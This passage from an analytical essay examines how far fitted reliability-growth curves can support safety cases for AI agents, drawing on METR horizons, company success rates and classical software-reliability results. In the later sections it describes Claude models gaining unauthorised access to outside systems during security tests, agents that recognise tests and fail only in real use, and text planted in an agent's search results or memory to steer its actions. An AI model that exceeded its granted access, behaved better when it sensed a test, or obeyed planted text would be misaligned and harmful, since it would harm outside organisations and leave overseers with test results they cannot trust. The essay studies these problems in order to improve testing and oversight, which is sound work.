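Converting these figures into hazards makes them comparable with METR's trend. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its total hazard over the task is −ln p. Over seven months, this fell from 1.47 to 0.78 for the shorter tasks and from 2.04 to 1.05 for the longer ones, a rate of halving about every seven and a half months. METR's latest trend implies a halving every six months. So the agents seem to have improved almost as fast on OpenAI's own work as on METR's benchmark, though from a much lower level.

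But the work changed during those months, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If a team gave its agents equal numbers of both, they would succeed 52% of the time. With four checks for every coding task, they would succeed 68% of the time without being any better at either.

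According to OpenAI's September post, researchers used agents much more for monitoring runs and for technical help between January and August, which may have raised the average success rate. They also delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which may have lowered it. Monthly success rates for each kind and length of task, published with the number of tasks behind each rate, would be the best way to tell how much the agents improved.

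The success rate also depends on how success is defined. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 100 researchers each delegate one task, and the judge finds 32 successes, 38 failures and 30 uncertain cases. The published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the other 30 succeeded. If failed tasks are more likely than successful ones to be judged uncertain, the published rate is too high.

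Human help also makes failures harder to count. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who redirects an agent halfway through a task is like a test driver who takes the wheel. It would be reasonable to count such a task as a success when measuring agents' usefulness, and as a failure when deciding whether to let them work alone.

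### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these undermine forecasts based on METR's horizons. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark estimates for the same models. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times either company's horizon.

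His most striking ratios use an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's, so the in-house horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

The 12-minute figure for OpenAI is consistent with the success rates in the table. If 2.8 hours is typical of the 2–4 hour tasks and 5.7 hours of the 4–8 hour tasks, a Weibull curve through the two October rates has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to OpenAI's figure, but it is a long extrapolation from two numbers. The curve is very flat, with a k of about 0.44 compared with 0.6 on METR's tasks. Long tasks are not much harder for these agents than medium ones, and the agents still fail short tasks fairly often.

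Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is more doubtful because it is an extrapolation from ECI, an index combining the results of many benchmarks, into METR's units, rather than a METR measurement. METR's own measurements for public models in November went up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. Assuming the usual shape of curve, that corresponds to about 4 hours at 80%. OpenAI's in-house horizon is about 20 times shorter than 4 hours, and Google's is about 27 times shorter.

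Even if METR's horizons were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, OpenAI's would still be about a ninth as long.

Naam plausibly attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are chosen. A computer must be able to mark them as passed or failed, which favors clear-cut problems. A researcher's request, by contrast, may depend on a conversation from last week or an unwritten preference. METR acknowledges the problem and has been trying to make its tasks more realistic.

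He also answers three objections: that ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 94% horizon is about a ninth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks could shorten the measured horizon about ninefold.

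This may also explain why, according to Naam, OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR extrapolations predicted, even though the hazard on long tasks fell almost as fast as METR's trend implies. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes depends on how agents do on very short tasks. If a fixed share of those tasks is impossible or badly specified, success on them levels off well below 100%, while success on four-hour tasks can still rise a lot.

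It would be easy to check whether that happened by looking at a sample of failed short tasks. If people could do nearly all of them, the agents are at fault, and Naam is right that the benchmarks greatly exaggerate how reliable agents are at ordinary work.

The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle from outside. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development in February and 26% in August, but these figures don't measure how often Claude succeeded. METR reviewed the company's progress in November and estimated that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

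Google's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more modest assessment, finding no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. It said that people remained involved even in the parts that agents were automating. One would expect this if agents needed help with most tasks longer than a few minutes, but also if computing power were the main bottleneck.

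These company records show that agents have become more reliable on some real work, but they are poorly suited to fitting a growth curve. They cover only two dates, which is enough to fit a straight line but not to determine the shape of a curve. The mix of tasks also changed between those dates, and the published rates combine results from whichever models researchers were using at the time.

### Lists of incidents without exposure

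Another possible source is the lists of AI failures that researchers compile from news stories and company reports. These lists are useful for learning how systems fail, but they do not record exposure. The number of incidents on a list is roughly

incidents listed = amount of use × failure rate × chance that somebody reports a failure.

An incident list gives only the number of reported failures, which depends on how many tasks agents do, how often they fail and what share of failures is reported. Suppose agents do a million tasks in one year, with a serious failure in one task per thousand, and 2% of those failures reach the news. The list gains 20 incidents. The next year agents do five million tasks, with a serious failure in one per two thousand, and the list gains 50. Agents appear more dangerous, although their failure rate has halved. If journalists lose interest and report only 0.5%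 of failures in the second year, the list gains about 12 incidents instead. Serious failures then appear to have fallen, although they have risen from 1,000 to 2,500.

The amount of use can change quickly. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every working day of its researchers, and 5.7 in October. The failure rate per hour would have had to fall by 46% in about two months to keep the number of failures from rising.

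A single entry can also represent many failures. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted bereavement fares, and the case is well known because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won. Nobody outside the company can tell how many other people got the same answer and paid the full fare, or how many asked and got the right answer.

Conversely, one mistake can produce several entries. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawals were due to a single sign error, which affected one argument and the work that depended on it. Depending on how failure is defined, the model failed once, three times or seventeen times, and a log that closed on the evening of 6 October would have shown no failures.

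For these reasons, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to estimate rates. They do the same with a new registry of agent incidents that links each entry to its sources. Researchers could estimate rates from these reports if registries also published how many copies of a system were in use and for how many hours, tasks or tool calls.

### What an agent failure log would have to record

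Fitting a growth curve to successive generations of agents would require a record of both failures and use over several years, like California's. Pan and colleagues say that no public source has such a record for agents. DR-AIR contains disengagements, attacks on classifiers and simulated driving errors, but nothing on agents built from language models. Studies of agents mostly use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers planted, so they can show how a failure spreads but not how often it happens in a real office.

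Zheng and colleagues think reliability data are scarce because developers care more about accuracy and speed, companies treat their failure records as secret, and universities often have nothing comparable to test. Agents add a further difficulty because both the model and everything around it change. Pan and colleagues list what a log should contain, and most of the items address problems that have already spoiled someone's estimate. The log entries below are invented examples for an agent that handles refunds.

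| What to record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| All use, including successes | 41,200 tasks and 310,000 tool calls in May | Failures can't be turned into a rate |
| Kind and length of task | Refund on two cards, 10 minutes for a person | Harder work looks like a less reliable agent |
| Versions of the model, harness, tools and memory | New model from 3 May, same refund tool | Nobody can separate a new model from a patch |
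| A fixed definition of failure, with severity | Wrong amount refunded, under $50 | Stricter users look like a worse agent |
| Help from people | Clerk corrected the amount | A rescued task counts as the agent's success |
| Cause and dates | Misread a date on 4 May, discovered on 19 May | One fault looks like many, and recent weeks look too good |
| Repair | Date check added on 20 May | Nobody can tell which changes worked |

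With several years of such entries, a company could test growth curves properly by fitting one to its first four or five generations, recording a forecast for the next before release, and comparing it with the results on the same kinds of task. Littlewood and his colleagues developed ways to score such forecasts in the 1980s. The difficult part would be keeping the definition of a failure the same for years while the agents take on new work.

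AI companies already collect much of this data. To produce its published charts, OpenAI must have recorded the length of each task, whether it succeeded and whether a person intervened. California required car companies to report their mileage and disengagements as a condition of testing on its roads, but AI companies still decide for themselves which of their agents' failures to publish.

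## What a fitted curve can support in a safety case

A company with a complete failure log could fit a curve to it, but a safety case also needs evidence about the agent the company is about to release. The most direct evidence is a long test without a failure.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

If an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs n to be so large that an agent at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

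(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. If the agent fails once, the 95% claim needs about 47,000 tasks in total. Even an agent that fails half as often as allowed, once in 20,000 tasks on average, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

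Agents suit this kind of test because a developer can run many copies at once. If each task takes ten minutes, one copy needs about seven months to complete 30,000 tasks, and a thousand copies need five hours. Checking the results is harder. A person who spends five minutes on each result would need 2,500 hours, and if an automatic checker misses half the failures, the test requires twice as many tasks.

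The tasks also have to differ from each other. Suppose a company runs 300 tasks 100 times each. If its agent resembles agent B, which always fails the same tasks, the 30,000 attempts amount to only 300 independent tests. They support a claim of one failure in 100 tasks, not one in 10,000.

None of this requires a growth curve or any assumption about repairs. A curve is tempting because it seems to justify claiming a lower failure rate than anyone has had time to test for.

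### Why growth models do not reach very low failure rates

Regulators want critical systems on airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not excessive, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

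They asked what a failure-free test would prove to someone with no prior opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person's probability of getting through another t hours is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If nothing else is known about a program, it has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing. Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. In one example, an assessor needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe that the program meets this requirement before the test starts.

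Fitting a growth model does not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to the failures of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute the slower growth to the shortage of evidence in failure records, which a more accurate model would not fix.

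In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (also 1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what would happen if a growth curve were exactly right. They used an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the probability by about three-quarters.

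Suppose this program controlled an aircraft and processed ten inputs a second. For the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be at most one in a billion, the program's failure probability would have to be below 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

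A correct curve cannot replace finding and repairing bugs, because it describes what happens when engineers do that work. If a program starts with 23 bugs and the engineers stop after the sixth repair, 17 bugs remain.

A developer might instead point to its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If n products in a row have met a requirement, and the assessor started with no opinion, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six successful model generations, that is 7/8, which leaves a one-in-eight chance that the seventh falls short. That risk is far too high for a dangerous application, even if the seventh resembles the other six, as the formula assumes.

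They are more sympathetic to improving a product in small steps, as mechanical engineers often do by replacing one weak part, testing the new part thoroughly and leaving everything else alone. This builds trust if the effect of each part on the whole is simple and well understood. Changing one permission in an agent's harness can meet that condition, but retraining its model cannot.

### How far these limits apply to agents

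Most agents do not need to be as reliable as flight software. A company that can tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 can test directly whether its agent meets that standard. Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate safeguards. For a refund agent, one such safeguard could be a fixed spending limit in ordinary code.

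Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check even the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. An emergency shutdown program might meet these conditions, but few agents would, because they work constantly and each task takes minutes.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) corrects the common belief that the two researchers had set a fixed limit on provable reliability, at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much one can prove depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. But as tests get longer, doubts about the tests themselves start to matter more than the number of runs. For an agent, those doubts would include whether simulated customers behave like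 real ones and whether the grader recognises a bad answer.

Some engineers would rather leave numbers out of a safety case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from defect detection rates, because the predictions did not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the evidence is weak, but they think a safety case should state how little confidence the evidence supports. Without probabilities, it is hard to determine whether one set of good practices prevents more accidents than another.

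### A worst-case bound on the remaining faults

One theory derives a guaranteed bound on reliability from testing and repair without fitting a curve. Bishop and Bloomfield first published the bound in 1996, and they explain and extend it in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

After testing for time t, a fault with failure rate λ adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure intensity, as in Lyu's derivation. A very frequent fault contributes little, because testers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). If the program started with N faults, then

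failure intensity ≤ N/(et),

whatever the rates of the individual faults.

For a program that began with 100 faults, the limit after 100 weeks is 100/(2.718 × 100), or 0.37 failures a week. The earlier examples with 100 faults stay below it, with an intensity at week 100 of 0.03 when all the faults were equally frequent and 0.18 when half were common and half rare. The limit N/(et) does not apply to the Musa–Okumoto curve, which gave 0.64, because that curve allows an unlimited number of failures.

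The bound holds for the average over many such programs, so a single program can be somewhat worse. For example, if all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 would remain after 100 weeks, give or take five.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that use stays the same, that faults act separately, and that programmers repair each fault at its first failure. If a fault causes d failures on average before programmers fix it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). Calculating the limit also requires an estimate of N from outside the failure record, such as the typical number of defects in programs of that size.

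The limit falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as much testing. With 100 faults, guaranteeing at most one failure in 10,000 tasks would take about 368,000 tasks of testing and repair. That is twelve times as many as the direct test, but the agent is allowed to fail during testing.

For an agent, the bound could cover faults in the harness, which programmers can count and repair. It does not work for the model, because nobody knows how to estimate how many situations a model handles badly. Retraining may also create new, untested ones, so the clock t would have to restart with every model generation.

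### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics is another way to use knowledge from outside the test. Before the test, an assessor states how likely they think each possible failure probability is, then updates those beliefs with the results. But nobody can honestly say how likely every possible value is for an event they have never seen.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

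In this example, the worst-case average failure probability before any testing is about 0.1, because the other 10% of belief could all be assigned to the possibility that the agent always fails. A thousand failure-free tasks lower it to 0.00014, and ten thousand to 0.000104. It never falls below 0.0001, however long the test, because the assessor never claimed that the agent might be better than that.

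The basic version still treats the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. That would matter for an agent with memory, because one test could affect how it behaves in the next.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to the cautious release of self-driving cars, in which a company starts with limited use and expands it as safe experience accumulates. They showed that this common-sense policy is sound under suitable conditions, and showed how much confidence it justifies.

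In a simple version, an assessor is 90% confident that a permission check makes it impossible for an agent to delete a customer's database. The assessor makes no claim about how often the agent would delete one if the check is defective. The agent then works for a while without deleting a database. The table compares the worst case under this belief with the formula for someone with no prior opinion.

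| Further use, compared with use so far | Chance of no deletion, no prior opinion | Chance of no deletion, 90% confidence in the check |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 91% | at least 99.6% |
| As much again | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| Ten times as much | 9% | at least 92.7% |

A record of safe operation justifies a small expansion much better than a large one. The record covers only one agent doing one kind of work, so a company that changes the model needs a reason to apply the record to the new model.

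### Replacing an agent with one thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study almost exactly this problem. An old system has a long record, and a new one takes over the same job in the same environment. Engineers believe that the new system is at least as reliable, but they may be wrong. Let c be their confidence that

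p_new ≤ p_old,

where p is the probability of failing on a randomly chosen demand.

Before the new system has run, this belief supports only a weak claim about its reliability. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and c is 90%. The new system's worst-case average probability of failure per demand is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.10, because the remaining 10% allows for a system that fails every time. Even if c is 100%, the assessor can claim only that the new system is as good as the old one.

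A short test changes this a lot. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The table shows the results of the researchers' formula for two values of c.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Worst-case average, c = 90% | Worst-case average, c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0039 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

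After 100 failure-free demands, an assessor who knew nothing about the old system would estimate an average probability of failure per demand of about 0.01. With the old record and 90% confidence, the worst case is 0.0014, about a seventh of that. The old record is therefore most useful early in the test and adds almost nothing after 1,000 demands.

The old record also keeps the result from falling below 0.001, however much testing is done, because the assessor has said only that the old system is probably better than 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse. To get a lower result, the assessor must say more about the old system, for example that it may have no faults. With 50% confidence that the old system is perfect and c at 90%, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to 0.000037. An assessor might justify such a belief about a small protection program, but not about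 an agent that already fails some of its tasks, unless the belief covers only a narrow kind of failure that something outside the model prevents.

A safety case could use a trend across model generations as a reason to think that the next model is no worse than the last. If all six of a developer's earlier upgrades reduced the failure rate, the formula for past successes gives a c of 7/8. The rest of the evidence would come from tests. The trend does not justify claiming in advance that the next model will be twice as good, even if a fitted curve predicts that.

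The value of c also has to apply to the specific type of failure being considered, because a new model may be better at refunds overall but worse at recognising fraud. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for ordinary bug fixes, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. Because retrained models have a record of regressions, even that assumption is worth checking for each serious type of failure.

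### Why the old record is a risky starting point

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessment of a new system can be too optimistic if it starts with the full range of beliefs about the old system, unchanged, and then updates them with test results. This can happen even when everybody is certain that the new system is no worse, which makes the method seem cautious.

Suppose the old system is equally likely to be excellent, failing once in a million demands, or terrible, failing once in 100. If the same two possibilities applied to the new system, a thousand demands without a failure would practically rule out the terrible one, and the estimated failure probability would be about one in 700,000 per demand.

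But the engineers may have improved a terrible system into a mediocre one that fails once in 1,000 demands. A mediocre system has a 37% chance of passing the test, so passing is much weaker evidence that the system is excellent. The correct estimate is then about one failure in 3,700 demands, nearly 200 times worse than the estimate that was meant to be cautious.

The effect is smaller with smoother beliefs. In one of the researchers' examples, the worst case after 100,000 failure-free demands is 0.000026, while reusing the old beliefs gives 0.000009.

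All of these results require the job to stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics covers an old system in a new environment that people believe to be no harsher. As a warning, they cite the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed its new environment would be no harsher. A company that upgrades its agent and then gives it longer tasks changes both the system and the environment, so neither version of the argument applies.

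### What safety cases for frontier AI rely on

Published safety case templates for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, use different arguments from those for aircraft or reactors. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments into four kinds, none of which starts from a fitted failure curve. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. A template by Goemans and colleagues from the same year develops the first argument for cyberattacks.

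The reports Anthropic has published since 2025 follow a similar pattern. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's 2025 review, Anthropic argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. That claim covers models nobody had yet tested, and it depends on their staying similar enough to the models that had been tested.

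Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that alignment tests would probably reveal severe problems, and that monitoring would probably stop some kinds of harm. One supporting claim comes close to an argument from a trend, since it holds that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. But the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

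Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A curve of failures on ordinary tasks would probably have indicated a falling risk, because the models were improving at those tasks.

METR uses a trend in capability rather than reliability. In June, its hardest software tasks could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capability, so METR also considered how earlier models had progressed and some information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Using the trend to fill the gap left by testing was reasonable, but the trend would not have revealed a sudden jump in capability.

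### How an argument from limited capability expires

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk from misalignment had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

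A safety case that relies on an agent's limited capability gets weaker as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the plan 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan 82% of the time. The same improvement helps an agent finish a long business task and a harmful plan, so a falling failure curve can be evidence against this kind of safety case.

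The argument can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's report covered the period to 15 July. By 23 September, METR (2026) had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, although it still considered the new model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A reader who applied the July conclusion to Mythos 5.2 in October would have been relying on a limit that no longer held.

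METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's separate argument on automated research, finding that the February 2026 version did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November review of the August version, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Rare failures and shared failures

Even if the model stays the same, common failures are a poor guide to rare and severe ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A curve fitted to failed coding tasks would have contained no information about this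 combination of events.

The failure rate is also hard to determine. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which this kind of failure was much less likely. Neither rate predicts what would happen if another partner made the same configuration error. Similarly, a falling disengagement rate is weak evidence about fatal crashes.

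Companies sometimes hope to catch rare failures by having several agents check each other. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how much this kind of redundancy could help. Suppose three versions of a program run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

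To prove that separately written versions of a program are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often two fail together. These joint failures are as rare as the system failure they wanted to avoid testing for. Copies of one AI model are less independent than Butler and Finelli's separately written programs, because the copies share every weakness. Even a different model may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

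### Attackers and agents that recognise a test

All the calculations so far treat tasks as random draws from an operational profile, but an attacker chooses tasks deliberately. If one strange request in a million makes an agent reveal customers' addresses, 30,000 ordinary requests will probably not include it. An attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon. Attacks may also come through material the agent reads rather than through a request. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted text in an agent's search results or memory, and the text later steered the agent's actions.

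Developers can hire people to attack an agent before release, and a growth curve could describe how quickly they run out of new attacks. But the curve would depend on their skill and persistence as well as the agent's weaknesses. It would not show how long a better-funded group would take to find an attack they missed.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks in normal use, recognises 99% of test tasks and never fails the ones it recognises. In a test of 30,000 tasks, only 300 would show its normal behaviour, so it would have a 74% chance of passing without a failure. If it passed, its developer would claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in normal use.

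Test recognition can make reliability appear to grow when it hasn't. If models never fail the tests they recognise, and one generation recognises half of its tests while the next recognises 90%, the measured failure rate falls by 80%, even though both fail equally often in normal use. The trend would look smooth and encouraging, and more tests of the same kind would show the same trend. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

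Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with monitored use. If an agent fails 1% of tests but 3% of similar tasks in real use, something is wrong with the tests. For the most serious failures, though, nobody wants to wait until enough have happened in real use to make that comparison.

### Uses that can tolerate a wrong curve

A fitted curve is most useful where a bad forecast wastes time or money and does not put anyone in danger. Planning a test is a good example. Suppose a company needs to show with 95% confidence that its next agent fails less than once in 200 tasks, and its curve forecasts one failure in 500. The company can choose between several tests that would all justify the claim:

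| Tasks in the test | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 94% |

Based on the forecast, the company would pay for 4,000 test tasks. If the agent is much worse than forecast, it will probably fail the test, and the company will have spent too much on testing. The safety claim depends on the test result, so an overly optimistic curve cannot make an unsafe agent pass.

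A curve can also help detect regressions. If it predicts 20 failures in the next thousand tasks and the new model has 35, Poisson variation would produce a result that bad only about once in 700 tests. The company should hold the release and look for a cause, which might be a weaker model, a broken tool or harder tasks. If failures tend to come in bursts, it should first widen the range of results it treats as normal, as Pan and colleagues did for Waymo. It should also check a result much better than the curve predicts, because the agent may have found the answers or recognised the test.

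Curves are less suitable for setting the limits of unsupervised work because estimates of 99% horizons are so uncertain. Testing the particular tasks a manager has in mind would take less work than working out which curve is right.

Finally, a capability trend can help a developer decide when to review a safety case, in addition to reviewing it after every change to the agent. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents in early December will be able to handle tasks about two and a half times as long as agents could in mid-July. A developer whose case depends on what its agents cannot do could schedule the next review for the date when the horizon is forecast to have doubled, and hold it earlier if a new model reaches that horizon sooner.
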